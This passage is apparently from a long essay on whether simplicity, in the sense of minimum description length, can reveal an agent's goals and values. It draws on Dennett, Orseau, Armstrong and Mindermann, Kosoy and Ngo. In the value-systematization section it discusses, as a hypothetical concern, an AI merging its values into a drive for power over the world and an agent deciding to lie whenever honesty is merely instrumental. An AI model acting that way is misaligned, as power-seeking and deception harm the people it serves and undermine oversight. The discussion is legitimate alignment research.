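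The view owes most to Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that a thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and expects it to act accordingly. In *Real Patterns* (1991) Dennett proposed a test for when such a description picks out something real. A pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found it. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In principle someone could build a chess computer out of these cells. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its moves by working out which move was best. These predictions would sometimes be wrong, but they would take far less work than using the rule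 to calculate every cell at every step.

Because the test allows errors, several patterns can pass it, as Ruth's 40-bit and 120-bit rules both do. Dennett thought that two interpreters could settle on different patterns in one person's behaviour because they traded simplicity against noise differently, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right.

A goal is a short description of behaviour only for someone who already knows how people pursue goals. Suppose that a general account of human planning takes 5,000 bits, each person's goals take another 50, and a mechanical rule for one person's journeys takes 120. For a single commuter, the mechanical rule is much shorter. For 72 or more commuters, describing their goals takes fewer bits in total, because the account of planning has to be stated only once. Someone who models only herself can't share the account of planning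 across many people, but she can use it to describe her meals, friendships and work as well as her journeys.

### A test for agency

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. Their observer watches a system that receives inputs and returns outputs, and keeps two mixtures of hypotheses about it. The device mixture, M_d, contains direct rules from inputs to outputs. The agent mixture, M_g, contains utility functions, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for its utility function. Each mixture starts with a probability of one half, so after the observer has seen the system's behaviour,

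P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where each term is the probability that the mixture gave to that behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. If exactly one of the four moves is best at every step, a goal that fits T steps with k mistakes gives them a probability of

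1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k) · 3^k].

Taking logarithms turns the first two factors into Quinlan and Rivest's code length for the number of exceptions, k, and their positions. The third factor accounts for which of the three wrong moves the triangle made each time. The agent hypothesis is therefore a two-part code with a goal in place of the rule.

Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes twelve more steps through empty cells straight towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. The agent mixture gives these steps a probability of about 1 in 52, which is a quarter for the choice of goal times a thirteenth for making no mistakes. The device mixture has to learn from scratch what the triangle does in this situation, and gives the same steps a probability of 1 in 455. The odds are therefore nearly nine to one in favour of an agent. If the twelve steps instead lead directly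 away from all four balloons, the odds are about 15,000 to one in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues also allow an agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so a triangle that occasionally turns towards another balloon still counts as an agent. But the observer knows the four possible goals in advance, and nobody knows a person's possible goals in advance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method was tested only in small gridworlds.

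When the list of possible goals is open, an observer has to distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more specific one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls this a demarcation problem. For example, Ruth may want exercise, or she may want to cycle by the canal on dry mornings when she has no early meeting. The more specific goal fits more of her mornings, but mostly because it comes closer to listing what she does.

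If the device mixture uses a universal prior over all programs, it includes an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best action. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to its description as an agent, so the odds in favour of agency can never rise above a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues also consider the speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the prior penalises devices for computation time but does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They suggest penalising utility functions more heavily, for instance by counting every bit twice. This may restore sensible verdicts, but the observed behaviour does not determine how large the extra penalty should be.

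### Utility functions that always fit

In an online dispute about how far this problem reaches, one participant claimed that every agent's behaviour has a description in terms of utility that is barely longer than its shortest description of any kind. This description uses the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and assigns a utility of 1 to whatever action the program selects and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this utility does exactly what the program does. Specifying the utility function takes only a fixed number of bits more than the program itself, however complicated the agent is.

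Opponents objected that a utility function ought to score states of the outside world. One of them imagined a machine with three states that moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each state has a fixed score, the score cannot rise at every step of that cycle. The defender answered by letting the score depend on the machine's current state, so that B scores highest from A, C from B, and A from C. Another example was a robot that replies "I would prefer not to" to every offer, even an offer to put it in a state with higher utility. A utility function that gives every state the same score fits this behaviour, since no offer can then improve on what the robot has.

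Some utility function always fits, as the defender said, so the fit is no evidence about the agent. The wrapper contains the whole program, so writing down what the agent supposedly wants requires already knowing what it will do. MDL never selects the description with a utility function, because it is always longer than the same description without one, by 15 bits if the wrapper takes 15 bits. One critic compared utility functions for people to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. Enough spheres can reproduce any planetary motion, but the description takes more bits than Newton's, because a scheme that can fit any motion has to give each one a low probability. The critic expected an account of a person's interests and tolerances to be shorter than a utility function, though nobody in the dispute measured either.

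Under the compression view, a goal is therefore informative about an agent if it makes the description of the agent's behaviour shorter than it could be without the goal. A description of a go program that includes the goal of winning is easily shorter than a list of its network's weights. The test is harder to apply with Kolmogorov complexity, because nobody knows what the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains. It might itself include a goal and a method of pursuing it.

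### Compressing the world instead of the agent

A similar-sounding result is about something else. johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that any agent that maximises expected utility is also minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the state of the world in a particular code. The code comes from the utility function. Give each state x the probability

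P(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z,

where u is the utility function, α is any positive number, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An efficient code for these probabilities spends log₂ Z − α·u(x) bits on state x, so each extra unit of utility saves α bits.

Suppose Ruth assigns 2 points to arriving dry and on time, 1 to arriving dry but late, and 0 to arriving wet. If α is 1, the three outcomes take about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits, so she shortens the expected description by arriving dry and on time more often. johnswentworth gives the example of a builder who turns piles of lumber into a house. In a code with short names for states that contain a house, the finished site takes fewer bits to describe than the lumber did.

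The expected length is the sum of the entropy of the world's state, which measures how unpredictable that state is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of states and the one the utility function defines. A maximiser can therefore be seen as making the world resemble a target model. The formula does not measure how complicated the agent's policy is. The builder may need a very complicated policy, and an agent with a one-line policy may leave the world in any state.

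Here too, "short" only means "preferred". One commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, since each hole makes the wall more complex. The reply was to choose a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions. Another commenter described an agent in a world with 2^100 possible states that likes all of them except 2^98 chosen at random. When that agent gets everything it wants, the description of the world's state shrinks from 100 bits to 99.58. The equivalence may still be useful for studying how agents affect their surroundings, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer a brief description of itself.

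### Separating preferences from planning

The agency test assumes that the observer already knows the agent's planner, which turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and ask whether an observer can infer the planner and the reward function together. They are interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer.

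In their setting, a person moves among a set of states and chooses from a finite list of actions in each. The environment determines the next state, possibly randomly. A policy π assigns one action to each state. A state may include the whole history, so a policy can depend on the past. A reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

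Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy. Ruth's behaviour is therefore compatible with a love of dry clothes, a hatred of them, or a love of stamp collecting that never affects what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

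It matters how much someone could lose by acting on the wrong reward function. Let V(π, R) be the total reward one expects from following π if the true reward function is R, and let V*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. The regret is

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Regret reaches its maximum, D, for some reward function R and policy π₀. If a helper follows policy π, the true reward function could be either R or its negative, −R. If it is R, the helper's regret is V*(R) − V(π, R). If it is −R, the helper could have followed π₀, so its regret is at least V(π, R) − V(π₀, R). These two regrets add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

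One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought its "no free lunch" theorem added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved about corrupted reward signals. Such theorems also tend to stop applying once one assumes that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The referee thought the paper's main contribution was its claim that this assumption does not help here.

### An agent that always goes left

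An agent in a long corridor might go left at every step because it likes going left and chooses the best action according to its reward function, because it dislikes going left and chooses the worst, or because its planner returns "left" whatever the reward function is. All three decompositions of its behaviour into a planner and a reward function predict the same actions in every situation.

Suppose that in some language the policy "go left" takes 20 bits to describe. The rule "choose the action with the highest reward" takes 12 bits, and so does "choose the action with the lowest reward". Turning a policy into a reward function that gives +1 to the action the policy selects and −1 to the other takes 10 bits, and reversing the signs takes 2. An instruction to ignore the reward takes 6 bits, and a reward function that is zero everywhere takes 3.

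| Decomposition | Planner | Reward function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes left, maximises | 12 | 30 | 42 bits |
| Dislikes left, minimises | 12 | 32 | 44 bits |
| Goes left whatever the reward | 26 | 3 | 29 bits |

The figures are invented, but the differences would stay small for a much more complicated agent, because each decomposition contains the policy once and adds a few instructions of fixed length. If the policy took a million bits instead of 20, each total would rise by the same amount, and the three totals would still be within 15 bits of one another.

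Armstrong and Mindermann use this to show that no compatible pair can be much shorter than these degenerate ones. Given any compatible pair, a program can apply the planner to the reward function to recover the policy, and then build a degenerate pair from the policy. If these steps take at most c bits to write in a reasonable language, every degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. The strength of the result depends on c, and the referee asked for an upper limit on it because the number of pairs that could lie within c bits of the minimum grows exponentially with c.

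Reversing the signs also works on pairs that are not degenerate. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) and is almost the same length. So even if an observer had found Ruth's true planner and reward function, a simplicity prior would hardly favour them over a pair in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants and is systematically bad at getting it. With the 2-bit difference in the table, the odds are only four to one, and another language could reverse them.

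Someone who wants to help the agent in the corridor for ten steps needs to know which version is true. If the helper moves the agent left k times and right the rest, the regret is 20 − 2k if the agent likes left and 2k if it dislikes left. Moving it left five times gives a regret of 10 in either case, half the worst possible, and any other k risks more. Under the shortest decomposition, in which the agent is indifferent, nothing the helper does matters.

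Adding running time to the measure of complexity does not remove the problem. The planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs can be almost as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone does not help either, since each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then build a hybrid that ignores rewards in some states and maximises a made-up reward in the others.

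### Is the true decomposition longer?

The corridor example has no true decomposition that a simplicity prior could miss, because nobody has a considered opinion about the biases of an agent that always goes left. People do have such opinions about one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with mostly informal arguments, that any pair of planner and reward function that agreed with them would have a much longer description than the degenerate pairs.

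Their main argument is that a realistic account of bias requires a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and this effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that treats anchoring as a bias has to specify the size of the effect for everything people buy. More generally, such a pair determines how far a person's choice falls short of the best one in every possible state. In the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere and takes almost no information to state. Armstrong's later *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so no one can extract them from the policy alone.

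Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary from person to person. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In studies of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that matches someone's judgement must therefore contain information about that person. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that scholars have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

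This argument has a gap, because a full policy includes speech. Ruth's policy includes every answer she would give if asked which of her habits were mistakes, and a short program might derive a reasonable decomposition from those answers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that her answers vary with her history and with how the question is put, so the program would have to specify which answers to trust. That might not take many bits. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* itself suggests that a machine that already understands human concepts might only need to be pointed to a collection of psychology research and told that it is roughly true. If so, the true decomposition may not be very long. But an equally short program could be built on the assumption that the same research is roughly false, and behaviour alone would not show which program to use.

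The referee who asked for a limit on c also thought the submitted paper had not justified its assumption that biases remain complex even given the policy, but later found the reply on this point convincing. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour but contained no experiments on people. The argument is therefore less secure about the true pair, whose length is a matter of judgement, than about the degenerate pairs, which are provably close to the minimum in any language that meets the condition on c.

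### Kokotajlo's analogy with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the argument would also discredit simplicity in physics, where most people trust it. Physicists explain the history of the universe as the result of applying laws to initial conditions, much as a policy is the result of applying a planner to a reward function. Degenerate pairs exist here too. One "law" might produce the actual history whatever the initial conditions were. Alternatively, the initial conditions might list the entire history, and the law might just output it. These pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest way of generating the history, yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity cannot help to find the laws of nature.

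He also argued that the conjecture about the true decomposition did not follow from the reasons given for it. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because the policy is complex too. Kokotajlo called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If it is true, the shortest description of the policy inside each degenerate pair is the true planner applied to the true reward function, so a search that started with the shortest programs would find the true pair first. Kokotajlo added that a description can carry extra information without being longer. The laws of physics, unlike a list of actual events, imply what would have happened under other conditions, yet they may be the shortest way to produce the list.

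In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong begins his answer with an invented rival to general relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories always make the same predictions, so a physicist would lose nothing by using the wrong one. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine would act very differently depending on which one it used. Under one account, Ruth might want her morning coffee, while under another it might be a habit she would like to break.

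Kokotajlo replied that physicists care about more than predicting events. They also want to know what would have happened if someone had published the launch codes for nuclear weapons, and a degenerate law would give the wrong answer. But this comparison supports Armstrong, because a policy already includes what a person would do in circumstances that never arise. If physicists knew what would happen under any conditions, they would have little left to disagree about, but knowing everything Ruth would do still leaves open what she wants.

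Armstrong compared the length of the true pair to the size of a compressed file. One file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, intricate one. The second file must be larger unless the intricate picture follows easily from the first. The shared picture stands for the policy and the intricate one for the person's biases. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what was in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already ran a planner on a reward function, specifying the biases would add almost no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible in principle, but took the lack of any known simple way to get from a policy to a person's biases as evidence against it.

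Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the true pair would be only a few bits shorter than the degenerate ones, and perhaps one or two bits shorter than its own negative. Kokotajlo replied that a search for short theories would not return a needlessly inverted version of a simpler one. This is a good reason to expect the true pair to come first, but a Bayesian who weighted the two by length would still give the inverted pair a substantial probability. Looking inside the programs would provide stronger evidence, since all of them would contain the true planner and reward function as working parts. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is not enough. He expects a mature theory of the brain to divide behaviour into many components, and people would then have to argue about which of them count as what a person wants.

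### Kosoy's criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a way to identify an agent's utility function that also uses simplicity but adds a measure of success. Let G be the agent's program and π_G the policy it carries out, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. The probability that G has the utility function U is then proportional to

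2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(π_G) ],

where π is a policy drawn at random from ξ and U(π) is the expected utility of following it. The numerator favours simple utility functions. The denominator is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well as the agent, so a utility function gains weight if the agent is unusually good at satisfying it. Taking logarithms gives a score in bits: minus the logarithm of that chance, less the complexity of the utility function.

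Suppose Ruth's full policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a random policy has a 2^(−150) chance of keeping her as dry and punctual as her own does. The following comparison of four candidates uses invented but consistent figures.

| Candidate utility function | Complexity | Rarity of Ruth's success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive dry and on time | 60 | 150 | +90 |
| Arrive wet and late | 62 | about 0 | −62 |
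| Every outcome is equally good | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Do exactly what Ruth does | 1,010 | 1,000 | −10 |

The criterion rejects the inverted preferences because almost any policy would make Ruth wetter and later than she is. It rejects indifference because every policy satisfies it equally well. It also rejects the wrapper, because although hardly any random policy would match the behaviour the wrapper describes, describing that behaviour takes more bits than its rarity contributes.

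The criterion avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that the planner tends to be good at getting what the agent wants. They say an observer needs extra premises of this kind, which they call normative assumptions. The assumption is plausible, but it can lead to regular errors being counted as preferences. For example, Ruth takes the bus for a week after a soaking. A utility function that includes a dislike of cycling in such weeks might take 20 extra bits to describe. If it also makes success like Ruth's rarer by a factor of 2^30, it scores 10 bits better overall, and her overcaution is counted as something she wants.

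Whether the agent in the corridor looks purposeful or merely repetitive also depends on the baseline, ξ. Kosoy suggests a simplicity prior, under which "always go left" is a common policy, with a weight of around 2^(−20). A preference for left that takes 30 bits to describe then scores about −10, no better than the wrapper. If the baseline were instead a random choice of left or right at each of 100 steps, only one policy in 2^100 would go left every time, and the same preference would score +70.

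Kosoy's criterion is part of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel that describes agents as computations the universe may or may not run. The theory requires that running more computations never makes things worse, so the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome. Kosoy considers the strongest objection to the theory to be that this seems to conflict with human preferences, since people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death.

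### When the agent studies itself

All these observers look at behaviour from outside. An agent that studies itself may also be able to inspect its own program, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her action fits opposite reward functions. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose so that Bob will like her, and call because his confidence has persuaded her that he has the tens. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she appears to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she appears to want Bob to win.

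This information is not in her policy, so an agent with access to its own code can rule out decompositions that its behaviour leaves open. But this assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The agent in the corridor might find that its program selects the action with the lowest value of some number. If the number is a reward, the agent is bad at getting what it wants, and if it is a penalty, the agent is good at avoiding what it does not want. The label might be a programmer's choice, and a human brain has no labels. Self-inspection therefore replaces a premise about the planner with a premise about what the parts of the program mean. The new premise may be easier to defend, since one can check whether a variable goes up when the cards improve, but it still goes beyond the observed behaviour.

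People also have feelings, which seem to settle at least whether they want something or want to avoid it. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a preference is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the agent. Humans find this interpretation natural, he says, because evolution gave them similar machinery for understanding themselves and one another. A commenter, Veedrac, replied that he does prefer a happy life to a life of agony, and that anyone who denies it is factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature. A scale could give hotter things lower numbers, and simplicity does not rule that scale out, but some things are in fact hotter than others. In his view, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show only that the numbers are arbitrary.

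Armstrong answered that an outside observer would still find no particular set of preferences in people, but that people have them in a subjective sense and can partly define them through empathy and reflection. This may be enough for an agent that studies itself, since Ruth, for example, does not have to convince an outside observer that being soaked is bad for her. If she assumes that what feels bad to her counts against an outcome, she can reject the inverted decomposition, which a simplicity prior could barely distinguish from the true one. She can also reject the planner that ignores all rewards, at least for choices in which she notices a feeling changing her mind.

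Her feelings are less useful for separating preferences from biases. In the week after a soaking she dreads the bicycle, perhaps because she minds getting wet that much, or perhaps because she overestimates the chance of rain. She would feel the dread in either case, so even an accurate report of her feelings, which people often cannot give, would not distinguish the two. Kokotajlo describes a person who seems to want to help the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and does not check whether the money does any good. Saying that the person wants to be seen as generous is shorter than explaining each of these facts separately, and fits them just as well. If the donor feels real concern about poverty, though, the shortest explanation and her feelings support different reward functions, and the donor needs a further assumption to decide how much weight to give each.

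## Whether an agent's values should become simpler

Suppose the donor in Kokotajlo's example accepts that wanting to be seen as generous is the shortest account of her giving. She can treat this account as a summary of the values she already has and note the occasions it gets wrong, such as an anonymous gift to a neighbour. She can also adopt it and stop making anonymous gifts, but that would change her values to fit the summary. The change would need a justification even if Armstrong and Mindermann were wrong and her behaviour did determine what she wants.

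### Seventeen judgements out of twenty

Suppose Ruth judges whether an act would be right in each of 20 situations. She then notices that 17 of her answers fit the principle that an act is right if it leaves the people it affects better off on the whole. The other three conflict with it. She would keep a promise to a friend who has died, although breaking it would help a living person. She would not read her sister's diary, although it would let her give better advice. She would visit her father in hospital before two strangers who need the company more.

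There are 1,140 ways to choose three cases from twenty, so Quinlan and Rivest's code uses about 10 bits to locate the three exceptions and another 4 or so to specify their number. If the principle takes 20 bits, the total is about 35 bits, while a plain list of the answers takes only 20. Stating the principle shortens the description once it covers enough judgements. With 200 judgements and 30 exceptions, the total is about 146 bits, compared with 200 for the list.

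With either number of judgements, the code keeps the exceptions, including the one about the diary. If Ruth deletes them, the remaining 20 bits describe a different person, one who would read the diary. MDL compares descriptions of the same data, so it cannot justify changing the data. Ruth can reasonably use it to predict that her next judgement will probably agree with the principle, but that is no reason to overrule her past judgements that disagree with it. To discard the exceptions, she needs some other reason to think they are errors or that she would be better off without them.

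### Value systematization

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares this to how physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. In a milder case, someone with many separate objections to harming nature becomes an environmentalist. The urge to systematise seems strongest in morality, since people rarely try to do this with their tastes in food.

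When scientists systematise beliefs, they weigh simplicity against fit with the data. When agents systematise values, Ngo argues, they weigh simplicity against the preservation of the values they already have, which he calls conservatism. One could write this as a choice of the principle H that minimises

L(H) + c · k,

where k is the number of judgements the agent gives up and c is the number of bits of simplicity that each of them is worth to it. Suppose a fuller principle that respects all three of Ruth's exceptions takes 50 bits. She should then prefer the 20-bit principle only if she would give up each exception for less than 10 bits of simplicity. The formula resembles a two-part code, but in a two-part code the second term is the price of keeping the exceptions, and here it is the price of losing them. Information theory determines the cost of keeping an exception. Only Ruth's values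 can determine the cost of losing one.

Ngo is mainly interested in how this could happen in AI systems. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, tends to find simple solutions. Developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. Sometimes a network that has already fitted its training data starts to do much better on new cases if training continues. Researchers call this grokking, and the usual explanation is that the network has moved to a simpler solution that generalises well. Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values". He also suggests that if developers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions it can describe and justify quickly.

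Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, the layers that process its input first can be hard to alter, and developers may want models whose central values don't change. Simpler values also aren't always broader. If an AI that values acquiring resources is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource, the narrower value of acquiring money may be simpler and may replace the broader one. Ngo calls this value concretization. He adds that once an agent has brought all but one of its values under a single principle, the remaining value is disproportionately complex, so dropping it makes the agent's values much simpler. Ruth's exceptions would be at risk of being dropped for the same reason, whether or not they were mistakes.

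Explaining why an agent's values might become simpler doesn't show that they should, and Ngo is mostly worried about the change. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise them into a goal of gaining power over the world. A person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo also doubts that simpler values make the whole agent simpler. Ruth can state her principle in one sentence, but to apply it she has to predict how everyone will fare, whereas following "don't read other people's diaries" requires no prediction. He thinks agents can avoid much of this extra computation by forming useful habits, but he expects a full answer to need a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

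### Whether an agent would choose the change

A commenter under Ngo's post objected that an agent would have no motive to systematise its values. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and discovers a simple W that generates all three, it still cares about X, Y and Z. It might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would check from time to time that W still served the original values. It would switch to W only if it also valued systematising strongly enough to outweigh its other values. The commenter imagined an agent that understands the world perfectly and cares only about Alice and Bob. When it makes plans on the scale of nations, it may promote the whole economy for Alice and Bob's sake, but it still treats everyone else's welfare as a means to theirs.

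Ngo agreed about this agent but replied that people's values are less definite. Someone who follows two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may not know exactly what counts as lying. He compared this with biology before Darwin, when people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory changed the idea of fitness and showed that the old one had been underspecified. Ngo argued that a capable mind will probably have ways to find and correct the parts of its thinking that do not make sense.

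The commenter answered that people with conflicting rules do eventually act, so they must be comparing the strengths of their values somehow. Another participant asked what would be wrong with following whichever value feels stronger at the time. An agent could also settle each conflict with a special case, and one contributor pointed out that chess experts' rules acquire more exceptions as the experts improve. Ngo insisted that people who follow moral rules hold inconsistent views. They may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, disapprove of pushing someone onto the tracks, and also believe that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference.

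Ngo's reply gives Ruth a good reason to extend her values to cases where she has no view. She can still keep the exceptions, by following the principle in new cases and her own judgement in the old ones. She may have trouble with new cases that resemble an exception, such as a promise to a stranger who has died, but a longer principle could settle those too. Inconsistency gives her a better reason to change, because if three of her beliefs cannot all be true, she has to give one up. The inconsistency does not determine which one, and the simplest remaining set may not be the one she has most reason to believe.

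The commenter's objection does not apply to deleting a value that other values always outweigh, because the agent saves the effort of considering it and still acts the same way. Suppose Ruth likes the canal route, but on every working morning her wish to be on time outweighs this preference. Dropping the preference would shorten the account of her values without changing any commute. But this is true only while her circumstances stay the same. Her policy also covers days off, when the preference would have led her to take the canal.

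### Moral intuitions as noisy data

The philosopher Nick Beckstead offered a different justification in his 2013 doctoral thesis, which compares moral theory to fitting a curve through noisy data. A scientist whose instruments make random errors draws a smooth curve that misses some of the points, because a curve through all of them would overfit. If moral intuitions are noisy too, a simple principle that conflicts with a few of them may be more reliable than those few.

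This is the right kind of argument for discarding Ruth's exceptions, since it gives a reason to think they are errors. But it depends on how noisy her judgements are compared with the principle, and she cannot tell that from her 20 answers. Suppose her judgement is wrong in one case in nine, the principle is wrong in one case in twenty, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 15 per cent of cases, and Ruth will be wrong in about 70 per cent of those disagreements, so she should usually side with the principle. If the two error rates are swapped, they will disagree just as often, but she will be wrong in only about 30 per cent of the disagreements and should usually trust her own judgement. Both assumptions predict three exceptions in 20 answers.

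Physicists can check an instrument against a better one. It is less clear what could check a moral intuition, or what the intuition is supposed to measure. Moral realists believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and on their view Ruth's answers could be noisy measurements of those truths. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the resulting difficulty as "map-making with no territory". Many anti-realists still talk as if they were investigating something, but if the outcome of the inquiry is what makes its conclusions correct, it is hard to say what an error would be.

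A commenter quoted on the page of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* thinks that realism fits simple values and anti-realism fits complex ones. If values depend on what humans are like, they can be as complex as human nature without violating Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. The commenter also thought that members of the forum dismissed realism too confidently, since 56.3 per cent of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards it and only 27.7 per cent favoured anti-realism. If the majority is right, there are moral truths for the curve in the curve-fitting argument to approximate. But those truths could be complicated, and noisy measurements of a complicated curve are no evidence that the curve is smooth.

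Some critics deny that simplicity counts in favour of a moral view. One forum participant wrote that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts but not to values. This seems right for the arguments about prediction. Solomonoff's bound, for example, limits the errors of a predictor that learns the right answer after each forecast, but nobody tells Ruth the right answer about the diary.

Philosophers have raised similar doubts about their own subject. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examined four explanations of why parsimony is a virtue in empirical theories. He found that none extends naturally to two well-known uses of parsimony in philosophy, arguing that everything is physical and arguing that there are no abstract objects. He concluded that positing fewer kinds of things has no evidential value in typical philosophical contexts. According to Marc Lange (2022),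 Elliott Sober examined the same question in 2015 and reached a negative but more cautious conclusion. Huemer's result does not refute the curve-fitting argument, because neither of his cases comes from ethics and a theory that posits few kinds of things may still take many words to state. But it suggests that the argument's defenders cannot assume simplicity counts in ethics just because it counts in science.

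Anti-realists can accept one version of the argument. Ruth may have fairly stable attitudes but have reported them imperfectly, because she was tired or misread a case. She can test this by considering the 20 cases again a month later. If the three exceptions were random slips, each with a 15 per cent chance of recurring, she would repeat all three only about once in 300 attempts. If she does repeat them, they are probably part of what she values. She can also check whether they have something in common. If all three had been about promises, a 6-bit clause might have covered them and saved the 10 bits needed to locate them, so MDL would have favoured the longer principle.

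Neither test detects a bias that affects all her answers. If Ruth always gives too much weight to people she can easily picture, she will do so again next month, and a principle fitted to her judgements will have the same bias.

### Values for explicit reasoning

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and ethics, has suggested that explicit reasoning needs values in a simple symbolic form. Someone who argues step by step, or calculates which option has the best expected result, has to start from values she can write down, and an intuition that responds to many details of a situation cannot be written down in that form.

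This is a good reason to have a short statement of one's values, but a statement can be useful in reasoning without being the final authority. Chess players who count a queen as nine pawns still give up the queen if it leads to checkmate. Ruth can likewise reason from her principle and then check the conclusion against her judgement, in the way that Ngo's critic expected an agent to use W. (Some people adopt simple rules as an aid to self-control, which is a different reason for having them.)

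In an online discussion he started in 2011, Wei Dai suggested something closer to replacement. He argued that intuitions are not yet preferences, and that a person who wants explicit preferences has to create them. She therefore needs a reason to include each one, but not to leave one out. On this view, Ruth's three exceptions would not count until she had argued for them. But she also needs a reason to adopt the principle, and her main reason is that it agrees with 17 of her intuitions. If those 17 count in its favour, the other three should also carry some weight.

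### The complexity of human values

The 2011 discussion was about a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no simple rule or small set of rules captures what people care about. He argues that evolution selected for reproduction, but our ancestors could not work out which actions would lead to it, so they evolved separate drives towards many things that helped, and people now value those things for their own sake. If he is right, Ruth will keep finding exceptions to any short principle as she considers more cases, and an agent that adopts the principle will lose much of what she cares about.

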